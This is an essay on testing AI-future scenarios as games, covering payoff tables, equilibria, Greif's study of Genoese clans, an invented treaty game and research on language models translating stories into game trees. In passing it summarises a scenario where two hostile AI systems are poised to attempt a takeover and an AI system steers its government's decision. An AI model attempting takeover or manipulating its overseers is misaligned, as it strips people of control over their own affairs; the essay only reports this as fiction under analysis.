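# Testing AI scenarios as games: would the actors do what the story says?

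## What a scenario claims about its actors, and what a game is

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded it in 1944, and economists, biologists and nuclear strategists have used it since. People also commonly use it to think about advanced AI, because so much there seems to depend on rivalry. For example, a state or laboratory might slow down for safety if it could count on its competitors to do the same.

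Much of the writing about that future instead takes the form of scenarios, which are narratives of how events might unfold, with named actors making particular choices. For example, a government might sign a treaty, or a laboratory might hide a result from its rival. Translating a scenario into a game is a way to examine whether its actors, given their aims, would really make those choices.

Narrative prose makes that question easy to miss. "The two governments agreed to a pause" reads like a plain report, but it also implies that each government chose to agree when it could have done something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines choosing this way, as acting "when an alternative action was available".

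In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario of about 6,000 words, Iranian drones strike an American company's datacentre in the United Arab Emirates in December 2027, and Russia and China warn that further American progress in AI could justify a nuclear response. The United States has just regained a narrow lead, and its leaders are tempted to ignore the threats, but their own AI system persuades them to make a deal. By the end of the year the United States, China and a handful of other countries have signed a treaty that shuts down roughly 90 per cent of the world's computing power for AI. In a comment printed below the story, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project describes an alternative in which perhaps the United States would have "simply kept racing and won everything". The story therefore claims that American leaders, at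 this moment, preferred the treaty to racing on. It makes a similar claim about every other signatory, and more such claims in 2028, when the treaty's burdens grow and some people talk of pulling out, but the signatories stay in. Anyone who models the story as a game has to write these claims down, whether or not they are right.

### The parts of a game

A much smaller story can illustrate the definitions. Two rival states, A and B, can each build superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work. Each can pause or race. Racing may bring the first-mover advantage, meaning what the winner of an AI race gains over the loser. It also risks loss of control, in which an advanced AI system escapes human direction, with harm to all sides.

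A *player* is an actor in the story who has choices and preferences in the game. A and B are players, but an inspector who only reports what she finds is not. A *strategy* is a full plan for what a player would do at every point where it might have to choose, for example "pause, but race if satellite pictures show B building a new datacentre". The plan to race is part of the strategy even if the pictures never show a new datacentre.

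A *payoff* is a number for how much a player values an outcome, taking into account everything the player cares about. If A likes a joint pause second best of four outcomes, that outcome can have a payoff of 3. Outcomes can include money, but also winning or feeling guilty, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* points out. If A's leaders would be ashamed to break a treaty, the payoff for breaking it already includes their shame, so someone who objects that the game ignores shame is disagreeing with the number chosen. Often only the order of the numbers matters. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 express the same preferences as 7,326, 12.6 and minus a million. Comparing A's 3 with B's 3 is therefore meaningless.

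When chance is involved, knowing the order in which a player ranks the outcomes is no longer enough. The player then compares *expected payoffs*, which are calculated by multiplying each possible payoff by its probability and adding up the results. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, imagine a United States that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It regards a Chinese superintelligence, controlled or not, as just as bad as losing control of its own. If those disasters score 0 and everything else scores 1, building has an expected payoff of 0.9 and holding back has one of 0.8, so the United States builds, fully aware of the danger. If it put the chance of China going ahead below 10 per cent, the same preferences would lead it to hold back.

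The two standard ways to set out a game are a *payoff table* and a *game tree*. A payoff table has a row for each strategy of one player and a column for each strategy of the other, with both payoffs in every cell. In one cell, for example, A pauses and B races, and the payoffs are 1 for A and 4 for B. A game tree shows who moves when, what they know, and which outcome each sequence of moves leads to. A tree for the pause story might start with A's public decision and branch into B's replies. The choice between a table and a tree depends more on what the players know than on when they move. If A decides in March and B in June, but B cannot find out what A decided, the game is the same as if they had moved at once, and a simple table of pause and race is enough. If B can see A's decision, B has two possible moves but four strategies: pause regardless, race regardless, copy A, or do the opposite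 of A.

A *profitable deviation* is a change of strategy by one player that raises its own payoff while the others' strategies stay fixed, as when A breaks a pause that B is keeping and ends up better off. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no single player has a profitable deviation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, even though one friend would have preferred the other shop.

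### One pause story, four games

States A and B each decide whether to pause or race without seeing the other's decision. Each state ranks four outcomes: both pause, both race, it races alone, or it pauses alone. Its payoff is 4 for the best outcome and 1 for the worst, and both states use the same ranking. The four tables below differ only in that ranking, and each cell lists A's payoff first.

Suppose to begin with that each state would like best to win alone and fears most being left behind.

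| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A does better by racing (4 against 3). If B races, A still does better by racing (2 against 1). B is in the same position, so both race and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who discussed such puzzles at the Rand Corporation in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two suspects deciding whether to confess. People who think a pause on superintelligence is hopeless usually have something like this table in mind.

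If each state instead fears losing control of its own system so much that it prefers a joint pause to winning alone, the joint pause is worth 4 to it and the solo win 3.

| Assurance game | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A wants to pause if B pauses and to race if B races, so a joint pause and a joint race are both Nash equilibria. The game is also called the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare each on their own. How sure A must be that B will pause before A pauses too depends on the sizes of the payoffs, not only their order. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a shared stag is worth 4, a hare 3 and a failed stag hunt 0, so a hunter who maximises expected payoff hunts the stag only if she is more than 75 per cent confident that her partner will too.

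Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game (they call it a trust dilemma), not a prisoner's dilemma, as it is usually described. Their argument rests on the claim that a state confident of its rival's restraint would rather not build superintelligence at all, because a race could bring war, loss of control or the collapse of the state's own political order. For someone who rejects that claim, the first table still applies. In their printed payoffs, the cell for a lone cooperator reads "2, 0". By the usual convention the row player's number comes first, which would give the lone cooperator 2, more than the 1 it gets when both defect, and cooperation would then be best whatever the rival did. Their argument works only if the numbers are read in the opposite order.

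If we instead swap the bottom two payoffs in the original prisoner's dilemma, each state believes that if both rush their projects, the result will almost certainly be disaster, which is worse than coming second.

| Chicken | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In Chicken, A wants to do the opposite of whatever B does. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The game has two equilibria in which one state races and the other gives way, and each state would prefer to be the one that races. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI safety risks built on games like these, lists a third, in which both players choose at random with fixed odds.

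Making both swaps at once removes the conflict.

| Harmony | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| A races | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

Pausing is now better for A whatever B does, and the joint pause is the only equilibrium. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025) ranks the outcomes in harmony slightly differently, with pausing alone above racing alone, but swapping those two doesn't change either state's best choice.

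Two comparisons therefore mostly determine which game a scenario describes: whether a state would rather pause or race if its rival pauses, and whether it would rather pause or race if its rival races. A prisoner's dilemma also requires both sides to prefer the joint pause to the joint race, and models of AI races do not always meet this condition. In a single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a lone unsafe developer gets 2.4, two unsafe developers get 2 each, two safe ones get 1 each and a lone safe one gets 0.6. Unsafe development is the better choice whatever the other developer does, and two unsafe developers are also better off than two safe ones. Game theorists call this deadlock. Over the whole race, unsafe developers also build up a risk of losing everything, and the totals become 59 each for two players who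 are always safe and 68 times (1 − risk) each for two who are always unsafe. Once the risk passes 9/68, or about 13 per cent, two safe players do better than two unsafe ones, which restores the prisoner's dilemma.

Two states can also rank the outcomes differently. Roussel and colleagues model one pause-or-race choice between a leader and a laggard, and vary, among other things, how bad loss of control would be compared with the value of winning safely. Their model contains Harmony, the assurance game, and a region where both states race, which includes the prisoner's dilemma. It also contains a region where the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. None of the four tables above can represent that case as it stands, because each gives A and B the same ranking.

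### What the check asks

To check a scenario, an analyst first specifies its game: the players, what each knows when it moves, the payoffs, and the options, including those the story leaves out. (Scholars who write "analytic narratives" do much the same for historical episodes.) The analyst then finds strategies that would produce the story's events if the players followed them, and checks whether any player would gain by changing its strategy while the others kept theirs. If a player would gain, its actions in the story go against the preferences the game gave it. If no player would, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

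For the one-shot pause story the answers come straight from the tables.

| Game | "Both pause" | "Both race" | "One races, one pauses" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | fails | passes | fails |
| Assurance game | passes | passes | fails |
| Chicken | fails | fails | passes |
| Harmony | passes | fails | fails |

Strategies are harder to identify when players can react to each other, because a story describes only what happened, while a strategy also covers what a player would have done otherwise. Suppose the payoffs are still those of the prisoner's dilemma, but now A announces a pause, B sees this, and B pauses too. One pair of strategies that produces this story is "A pauses; B copies A". A has no profitable deviation, because if it raced, B would race as well, and A would get 2 instead of 3. But B does have one, because once A has paused, B can race and get 4. So the story fails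 because of B, and a repair should focus on what might keep B from racing. If B's strategy had been "pause regardless", A would have had a profitable deviation too. The AI Futures Project's scenario does describe one response that is never triggered, since its two hostile AI systems are ready to attempt a takeover if the treaty collapses. Such a response can sustain an equilibrium even if the player would never actually carry it out. A stricter test, subgame perfection, rules out equilibria that depend on responses like that.

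A game doesn't test whether a story is technically possible. In the same scenario, American inspectors can recognise one particular AI model on a foreign server by its "fingerprint", which the author marks in a footnote as highly uncertain. Whether inspectors could do this is a question for engineers. The game assumes an answer, which affects the players' options and payoffs. For example, cheating has a higher payoff if inspections catch nobody.

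The check does not produce a probability either. In the assurance game, a joint pause and a joint race both pass, and the table gives no way to choose between them. As Roussel and colleagues put it, the framework identifies stable outcomes but does not predict which strategy the other player will choose. Some scenarios are offered as proposals rather than predictions. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later publication by Kokotajlo's team, this way in their introduction to a podcast interview with him. Calling such a plan improbable misses its purpose, but one can still ask whether the governments in it would keep to it.

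People can also act a story out, as in the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises, where participants play the actors in an imagined crisis. Kokotajlo finds the scenario's sudden turn to a grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, but takes it seriously because such things happen quite often in those exercises. That is evidence about what particular people did in a role, given their own motives and mistakes. The game check needs payoffs rather than participants, but it is only as good as those payoffs, and how heavily a profitable deviation should count against a story is also open to argument. If people in exercises keep honouring a treaty that the game gives them reason to break, either the payoffs omit something those people care about or the people have overlooked a move.

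## How a story is turned into a game

Political scientists and economists have been turning stories into games for decades, though their stories are about the past. The approach takes its name from *Analytic Narratives* (1998), a book in which Robert Bates, Avner Greif, Margaret Levi, Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and Barry Weingast each studied a historical puzzle, from the clans of medieval Genoa to the cartel that regulated coffee prices between 1962 and 1989. An analytic narrative combines ordinary storytelling with a model, usually a game, of the choices that people in the story faced. Mongin (2019), in a survey also titled *Analytic Narratives*, credits the first such work on war to O. G. Haywood, an American air force colonel who in the early 1950s modelled two battles of the Second World War.

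The five later replied to their critics in *Analytic Narratives Revisited* (Bates, Greif and colleagues, 2000), which offers a few guidelines. The most useful here is to move back and forth between the narrative and the model. The researcher builds a game from a first reading, compares its implications with the record, and changes the game if they fit badly. Bates started his study of the coffee cartel with a model of a few large sellers and ended with one that included politics. The researcher has to discard a model if the explanation keeps needing forces from outside it.

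They also warn against starting from a standard game. They think the prisoner's dilemma and its relatives are often uninformative because so much depends on context. This warning applies to the four pause tables too. Someone who assumes a scenario is a prisoner's dilemma before reading it has already decided what the actors will do.

### From sentences to a tree

In *Analytic Narratives and Case Studies*, Levi and Weingast (2022) start by extracting the actors, goals, options and rules from the narrative. A scenario about the future needs the same treatment. Language models can now do some of this work, but both they and people can make mistakes at every step.

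Choosing the players usually means treating a group of people as one player. In *Building a State*, a chapter of his 2006 book, Greif treats each Genoese clan as a single actor for simplicity, though he knows that clan members sometimes quarrelled. In 1144, for example, one Embriaco swore to commit no hostile acts against another. This simplification does no harm unless conflict within a group drives the story. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, an AI system talks American leaders into a deal. If that system has aims of its own, a game with a single player called "the United States" leaves out perhaps the most important choice in the story.

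The next step is to mark the decision points, which a narrative can hide. Bates and colleagues complain that historians describe the secret late-night meetings of the winter of 1853–54 but never ask why Democratic leaders agreed to repeal the Missouri Compromise, a decision that turned out to be a disaster for their party. In stories about AI, a common mistake is to count a treaty as one decision. After the parties decide to sign it, they must keep deciding whether to comply for as long as cheating is possible.

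At each decision point, the analyst lists the options the player had, including those the author never mentions. Levi and Weingast cite the historian Niall Ferguson's point that to understand why Britain entered the First World War, we need to know what the British thought would happen if they stayed out. Authors tend to mention the alternatives that make the chosen course look sensible. For example, the governments in a scenario might have to choose between a treaty and a catastrophic war, with no mention that they could sign the treaty and then cheat. If the game includes only the options the author mentions, nearly any story will pass the test.

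It is also easy to assume that the players know too much, because the author and the reader know everything. James II of England tried to reshape Parliament in 1687 and lost his throne the following year. As Bates and colleagues point out, he wouldn't have tried if he had been sure the elite would remove him, and the elite wouldn't have revolted if it had been sure of losing. A game in which both sides know in advance who will win therefore can't produce the Glorious Revolution. Similarly, if a laboratory in a scenario hides a breakthrough, its rival's moves in the game can't depend on that breakthrough.

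Some events in a story are not decided by any player. A satellite may or may not pass over at the right moment, and a new AI system may or may not turn out to be controllable. The analyst treats these events as moves by chance and gives each outcome a probability. The usual mistake is to do the same with a player's decision. Katzke and Futerman's 20 per cent chance that China builds superintelligence is enough to work out what the United States should do, but it leaves out why China might build it and what could change its mind. Mongin thinks this shortcut is sometimes acceptable, but sees no general rule for when.

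People also make the opposite mistake and blame a bad choice for a result that came from bad luck. Before Waterloo, Napoleon sent off a large part of his army under Marshal Grouchy, probably to keep the Prussians from joining Wellington. They joined him anyway, and Napoleon lost. In Mongin's game of the campaign, sending Grouchy was Napoleon's best strategy given what he knew. Some evidence suggests that circumstances then went against Napoleon and that Grouchy misunderstood the plan.

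Payoffs are the hardest part. If they are inferred from the story's events, the check is circular and every story will pass it. For example, a state that kept the treaty would be assumed to have preferred keeping it. Levi and Weingast give an example of how little behaviour alone can tell us. A country maintains a large and expensive army, and its opponent does not attack. The events would be the same whether the army was deterring the opponent or the opponent never had any interest in attacking and the army was a waste of money. Choosing between these explanations takes evidence from outside the game about what the opponent wanted and believed.

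The last step is to find the story in the finished tree. It should be a single path from the first move to one of the endings, and if no path fits, an earlier step left something out. The moves in a tree may not match actual events or their order, though it is easy to read the tree as a timeline. One of Greif's games has a move called "challenge", which Mongin doubts can stand for any actual deed by a Genoese clan. He also notes that the city's governor moves last in that game because this suits the theory, not because events happened in that order.

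### The clans of Genoa

Shortly after 1096, the Genoese set up a self-governing commune led by elected consuls. Two clans, the Manecianos and the Carmadinos, had the money and military force to make it work. They kept the peace until 1154, but Genoa won few trading privileges in that time. Foreign rulers granted these privileges, which were ports, customs reductions and legal rights, to cities whose fleets they wanted on their side, or at least not against them. After 1154 the clans cooperated and trade boomed, but in 1164 they went to war with each other. Genoa had consuls the whole time, so a change of constitution can't explain any of this. It's also puzzling that Pisa, with no more than 60 per cent of Genoa's population, had privileges from Byzantium to Spain by 1154, far more than Genoa.

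Greif's first game has the two clans as players and repeats without end. In each round both clans decide whether to cooperate in piracy. They share the income from piracy and from Genoa's existing privileges, and each then decides how much to spend on soldiers and whether to attack the other. An attack leads to a costly war. The winner takes all later income from the privileges, the loser gets nothing, and joint piracy ends for good. A clan has no reason to attack as long as

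δ × (value of peace) ≥ δ × (chance of winning) × (value of control) − (1 − δ) × (cost of war)

The value of peace is the clan's share of the income in each round, minus what it spends on soldiers. The value of control is what the clan would earn per round, on average, if it alone controlled the city. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the clan cares about the next round compared with this one. It appears on both sides because the benefits of peace and of control start in the next round. The factor 1 − δ spreads the one-off cost of a war over all the rounds. In equilibrium, which Greif calls mutual deterrence, each clan has just enough soldiers to make this condition hold for the other, so neither attacks.

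A new privilege makes Genoa more valuable to seize. It also makes joint piracy less valuable, because the Genoese could not raid a ruler who had granted them privileges. Each clan then has more to gain from an attack and less to lose, so both need more soldiers to keep the peace. If Genoa had the number of privileges that maximises the clans' total income, having slightly fewer would barely reduce that income but would save money on soldiers. Each clan would therefore rather stop short of that number.

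In 1154 the German emperor Frederick Barbarossa crossed the Alps with a large army to reimpose his rule on the cities of northern Italy. A clan that seized Genoa would now have had to face him without the other clan's help, so control of the city was worth less, and the clans could acquire more privileges without tempting each other to attack. They served together as consuls for the first time in 49 years, and Genoa gained privileges in Spain, North Africa, Byzantium and Sicily. In the best of the next nine years, long-distance trade was fourteen times its 1155 level, based on the only notary's register that survives from the period. By 1164 civil war had broken out again in Germany and the emperor was no longer a threat, but Genoa still had the privileges. Greif argues that control of the city was now worth so much that mutual deterrence was no longer an equilibrium. The clans fought from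 1164 to 1169 and again from 1189 to 1194.

The second game is about how the fighting stopped. In 1194 Genoa brought in a *podestà*, an outsider who governed the city, usually for one year, and came with his own soldiers. Historians had struggled to explain why such a man could keep the clans apart without making himself dictator. In Greif's game, one clan decides whether to attack the other, the second clan decides whether to fight back, and the podestà then stops the attacker, stands aside or joins the attacker in return for a reward. The equilibrium has three parts:

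- The first clan does not attack.
- The second clan would fight back if attacked.
- The podestà would help the second clan, but only if it fought.

The podestà stays honest because he is weak. If he helped one clan win the city, it would pay him no more than he could expect to get by fighting it, which for a weak podestà is little or nothing. He does better to protect the peace and collect his wage. But he can't be too weak, because he and the defending clan together must be strong enough to deter an attack. The two clans must also be roughly equal, or his small force could not decide a fight between them.

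Genoa's rules fit this quite closely. The city paid the podestà generously, and his force was moderately sized. He and his close relatives could not marry, buy property or do business in Genoa, which made it harder for a clan to win him over. After his term he had to stay for fifteen days while auditors examined his conduct, and then leave the city for several years.

The better evidence comes from facts that are not inputs to either game. A single clan, the Visconti, held 65 per cent of Pisa's known leadership posts until 1153, so Pisa had no balance between clans to protect and could collect privileges freely. In Genoa, the Manecianos gained control of the city's possessions in the East after the First Crusade. They more or less abandoned the consulate after 1122, as we'd expect of a clan that had little to gain from further privileges. By 1143 Genoa's clans were spending heavily on fortifications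 against each other, although the city was at peace.

Still, Greif knew how Genoa's story went when he built the games, and one comparison city can't rule out other reasons for Pisa's head start. Some critics also object that the podestà was the German emperor's idea, so there was no need to explain why the clans would want one. The emperor's agent did propose the first podestà. But when that podestà died, the Genoese appointed another without asking the emperor, and they kept the system going after he threatened to treat them as rebels. This suggests to me that the arrangement suited them, whoever proposed it.

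Greif could look up who had served as consul and which privileges the city held, though critics such as Jon Elster object that historians still have to guess at motives from behaviour. A story set in the future has no such records. The payoffs in an AI scenario rest on the author's hints, on how governments behave today and on judgement, so it's important to say which numbers the result depends on and to try others. The method also suits some stories better than others. In *Analytic Narrative* (2010), an encyclopedia entry, Mongin argues that it works best for actors who deliberate, who are individuals or can be treated as individuals, and whose desires we can tell apart from their beliefs. Two governments in a treaty crisis come fairly close to this, but millions of people gradually handing their decisions over to AI do not.

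### A treaty story

The following scenario is invented, and short enough to translate completely.

> Leader and Rival have the two most advanced AI programmes in the world, and Leader is far ahead. After several frightening accidents, they sign a treaty to pause work on more capable systems. Rival warns that it will bomb Leader's datacentres if it catches Leader breaking the treaty. Leader's president asks her advisers about a secret project. They tell her that inspectors would have an even chance of finding it in time, and that a system built so quickly would have about a one in five chance of escaping human control. If the system stayed under control, Leader would dominate the world. She decides to keep the treaty, and the pause holds.

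The players are Leader and Rival. The president and her advisers can count as one actor, since the story doesn't depend on any disagreement between them. The inspectors only report what they find, so the game includes their reports as chance events. If Leader could bribe them, the inspectors would have to be players too.

The game starts after the signing, when Leader chooses whether to comply or to break out in secret. Rival is too far behind for a breakout of its own to be worth modelling. It makes a decision only if the inspectors find Leader's project. It can then carry out its threat or acquiesce, meaning it lets the project continue. Acquiescing isn't in the story, but Rival could plainly do it.

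Chance decides two things in the game. The inspectors detect a breakout with probability 0.5, and a breakout that nobody stops leads to loss of control with probability 0.2. Both numbers come from the president's advisers, and the game assumes that Rival believes them too. It also assumes that a strike always stops the project, and that the risk of losing control is the same whether or not Rival has found out. A real project might well rush once its rival knew about it, which would make this last assumption too optimistic.

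Each ending needs a payoff for both states. Loss of control is the worst ending for both, so both get 0. Leader's best ending, worth 10, is to dominate the world with a system it controls. Leader is choosing between gambles, so the sizes of the numbers matter. Giving the pause a 6 means that Leader would be indifferent between the pause and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of dominance and a 40 per cent chance of loss of control. That seems reasonable for a government frightened enough to sign the treaty but tempted enough to ask about a secret project. If Rival strikes, Leader loses its datacentres and the treaty and may be at war, but humans are still in charge, so Leader gets 2.

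Rival likes the pause best because it protects against both accidents and Leader, so the pause gets a 6 on Rival's own scale. Domination by Leader gets a 2, since Rival would survive but have little say over its future. A strike gets a 1, because Leader is the stronger state and would probably hit back. The strike's payoff is the most open to dispute. Our only evidence is Rival's public warning, and a government can issue such a warning whether or not it would want to carry it out. Readers who think Rival would rather fight than live under Leader's domination would give the strike a higher payoff.

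The whole tree looks like this, with Leader's payoff first:

- Leader complies, and the pause holds: **6, 6**
- Leader secretly breaks out
  - Inspectors detect it (probability 0.5), and Rival chooses
    - Rival strikes: **2, 1**
    - Rival acquiesces
      - Loss of control (probability 0.2): **0, 0**
      - Leader keeps control of its system (probability 0.8): **10, 2**
  - Inspectors miss it (probability 0.5)
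    - Loss of control (probability 0.2): **0, 0**
    - Leader keeps control of its system (probability 0.8): **10, 2**

The story is the first line. The tree has six endings, but each player has only two strategies. Leader can comply or break out, and Rival can plan to either strike or acquiesce if the inspectors find something. Rival never moves in the story, but Leader's choice depends heavily on Rival's plan, so solving the game includes working out which plan Rival would really follow.

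When the inspectors report nothing, Rival can't tell whether Leader is complying or hiding its project well. This doesn't matter in this tree, because Rival has no move in either case. If Rival could also strike on suspicion alone, it would have to make the same choice in both cases. Game theorists call a set of points that a player can't tell apart an *information set*.

Drawing the tree also brings up possible moves that the author may not have considered. For example, Leader might offer to shut the project down once Rival had found it, or Rival might respond with a crash programme instead of bombing. If the author thinks either could happen, the tree needs another branch, and the payoffs may need to change as well.

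## Using language models to build the game

A language model can attempt every step that turned the treaty story into a game tree, from listing the players to putting numbers on the endings. Researchers have tried this on a Shakespeare play, textbook games and a real nuclear crisis.

### Romeo and Juliet

*Charting the Shapes of Stories with Game Theory* (Daskalakis, Gemp and colleagues, 2024) used Google's language model Gemini to turn the end of *Romeo and Juliet* into a game. By then Romeo is in exile for killing Juliet's cousin, and her family wants her to marry Paris. Juliet takes a potion that makes her look dead, but the message explaining the plan never reaches Romeo. He finds her and kills himself, and when she wakes she kills herself too.

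The team first asked Gemini for the main characters and their decisions, which gave them the path the play follows. They then asked what else the characters could have done. For Juliet, Gemini listed three options: marry Paris, fake her death, or kill herself. It estimated the chance of the message reaching Romeo in time at about 30 per cent and scored the endings from each character's point of view. Gambit, a program for solving games, then computed the equilibria. The researchers say people still had to do a lot of the work by asking the right questions.

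They solved two versions. Game I starts with Juliet's choice. In equilibrium, she fakes her death and Romeo chooses to live. He hasn't heard about the plan, but when he finds her body he should conclude that she is alive, because faking her death is her equilibrium strategy. If Game I is the right game, Romeo made a mistake in the play by killing himself.

Game II adds a chance event at the start: grief may overwhelm Juliet after the recent deaths and Romeo's exile, in which case she really kills herself. Gemini estimated the probability of this at 80 to 90 per cent. If grief doesn't overwhelm her, in equilibrium she marries Paris half the time and fakes her death the other half. Romeo, who can't tell a real death from a faked one, kills himself.

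Romeo's choice changes because he would usually be right to believe that Juliet is dead. If the chance of grief is 85 per cent, then in 100 tellings of the story Juliet would really die at the start in 85, and in about 5 she would fake her death without Romeo getting the message. A Romeo who found her and believed she was dead would be right in 85 of those 90 tellings, or about 94 per cent of the time.

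Daskalakis and colleagues say a game *rationalizes* a story if the story's path has positive probability in equilibrium. Game II rationalizes *Romeo and Juliet* because Romeo acts rationally in it but is unlucky. Game I doesn't, because he acts irrationally.

"Positive probability" is a weak requirement, because even one in a million would meet it. With the numbers above, the play's own path would come up about once in twenty tellings. The result also depends on a tie. Romeo's strategy in Game II involves no randomness, so Juliet would choose at random between Paris and the potion only if both were worth exactly the same to her. If marrying Paris were worth slightly more, she would always marry him, and the play's ending would have zero probability.

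Failing the test isn't conclusive either, because the team looked at only one equilibrium in each game, and the story could still be on the path of another. They used the *limiting logit equilibrium*. To find it, Gambit in effect starts with players who often make mistakes, though serious ones less often, and tracks how their play changes as the mistakes disappear.

The bigger problem is that the verdict on Romeo changed so easily. Adding one node made him unlucky rather than irrational, and a similar change can do the same for the actors in almost any story, so anyone who keeps looking for a game that rationalizes a story will probably find one. Suppose a government signs a pause and its rival immediately races ahead, which makes signing look foolish. If we add an earlier chance event in which the government's spies report that the rival has shut down its datacentres, and make such reports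 nearly always correct, signing becomes a sensible gamble that went wrong.

An added node needs its own evidence. Game II has some, since Juliet threatens to stab herself in Friar Lawrence's cell. But the researchers told Gemini to assume that overwhelming grief would lead to suicide, and the figure of 80 to 90 per cent rests on Gemini's judgement alone. The researchers consider it a strength that several games can rationalize one play, because readers disagree about Juliet's motives. That's fair for literary interpretation, but when a scenario is supposed to pass or fail, the analyst should settle the tree before solving it and be suspicious of any node added afterwards.

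Daskalakis and colleagues hope eventually to work out the hidden incentives in a real organisation from its emails. They accept that such a game should be judged not only on whether it rationalizes the events, but also on whether it includes the key decisions and has believable payoffs and probabilities.

### From a description to a tree

Other researchers have measured how accurately language models translate text into games, using short descriptions with known answers. The first attempt is now mostly of historical interest. *Autoformalization of Game Descriptions using Large Language Models* (Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 110 descriptions of five standard two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. GPT-4o had written most of the descriptions itself, by moving the games into settings such as business, politics and war. Five descriptions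 were incomplete or ambiguous. GPT-4o translated 88 per cent of the other 105 correctly, and most of its errors were wrong payoffs.

*Generative Agents for Multi-Agent Autoformalization of Interaction Scenarios* (Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi, 2024), a follow-up, tested GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on descriptions that gave the payoffs as numbers and on others that only implied them ("minor sentences", for example). Both models got 86 per cent right when the descriptions included numbers, but only 67 or 68 per cent when they did not. They did worst on Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Without numbers, Claude got 34 per cent of these right and GPT-4o 30 per cent, perhaps because some descriptions named the winner without saying that the other player lost.

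These games all fit in a table with two rows and two columns. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (Deng, Wang and Savani, 2025) covers game trees. Models struggled with information sets when they tried to write the whole tree at once, so the paper splits the task into two stages. In the first, the model works out only the information sets and the part of the tree around them. In the second, it uses that answer to write a program that builds the whole tree for Gambit. If the program crashes, the model is given the error message and tries again, up to three times.

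The 18 test games include rock-paper-scissors, a three-card version of poker and several games that the researchers altered or invented so that a model couldn't simply remember the answer. Each model had five separate tries at each game, and the researchers checked the trees by hand. GPT-4o, the best of three OpenAI models, got every game right at least once but only 11 of the 18 right all five times. Adding the first stage made a large difference when players lacked information:

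| GPT-4o | Right at least once | Right all five times |
|---|---|---|
| 11 games with hidden information, without the first stage | 2 | 1 |
| The same 11 games, with the first stage | 11 | 4 |
| 7 games without hidden information, without the first stage | 7 | 5 |
| The same 7 games, with the first stage | 7 | 7 |

One of the games, Nuclear Crisis, resembles an AI scenario. Country A can ignore a provocation or escalate. If A escalates, Country B can back down or escalate too. If both escalate, each chooses between retreating and detonating without knowing the other's choice. The tree has only five decision points and six endings, but GPT-4o got it right in two of its five tries.

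Mistakes about what a player knows can be hard to spot. In another test game, a leader chooses S or C, and a follower sees the choice but has a small chance of misreading it. The follower can't tell a correctly read S from a C misread as S. In a sample answer from the first stage, GPT-4o's notes grouped the two cases in which the follower reads correctly. Taken literally, the notes describe a follower that knows whether it misread the choice but not what it read. GPT-4o still built the right tree in four of five tries. A model of treaty inspections with this grouping mistake would run without an error message but give wrong answers about when cheating is worthwhile.

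Deng and colleagues also tried their method on the earlier set of two-player games, plus two more, and got all 112 right within two attempts. But as in the earlier study, they stopped at the first correct answer, which only works if somebody can recognise one.

### Newer models

Much of the work since then has turned the rules of a game into a working program. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had a language model write the rules as Python code from a description and some examples of play. A conventional planning program then used the code to choose good moves. Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, trained a small model to write such programs. The model improved on games with and without hidden information, but those with hidden information remained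 difficult for it.

The usual way to check these programs is to play random moves and see whether the program predicts the results. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) found that a program can pass this check and still be inadequate for strategic play. Random moves may never trigger a rare rule that a good player would exploit. In a treaty story, the rule for what happens after a violation can be one of these.

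*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, November 2026) tested five newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The models wrote 135 versions of nine simple games. All but one ran properly, but only 28 had exactly the same structure as the researchers' own version. Some of the differences are harmless, since the scoring also penalises a model for describing the same events in finer detail. Others change the game. For example, Opus 5 added extra bids to a bidding game with two permitted bids and ended up with 101 states. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning for these games, so the results probably understate what the models can do.

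In open-ended situations, most of the models had the opposite problem and left things out. The two strongest models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each wrote 11 valid games for these situations. Ten of Opus 5's games included chance events, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Only one of GPT-5.6 Sol's games gave any player a choice between actions. When nobody has a choice, nobody can do better by deviating from the story, so any story would pass.

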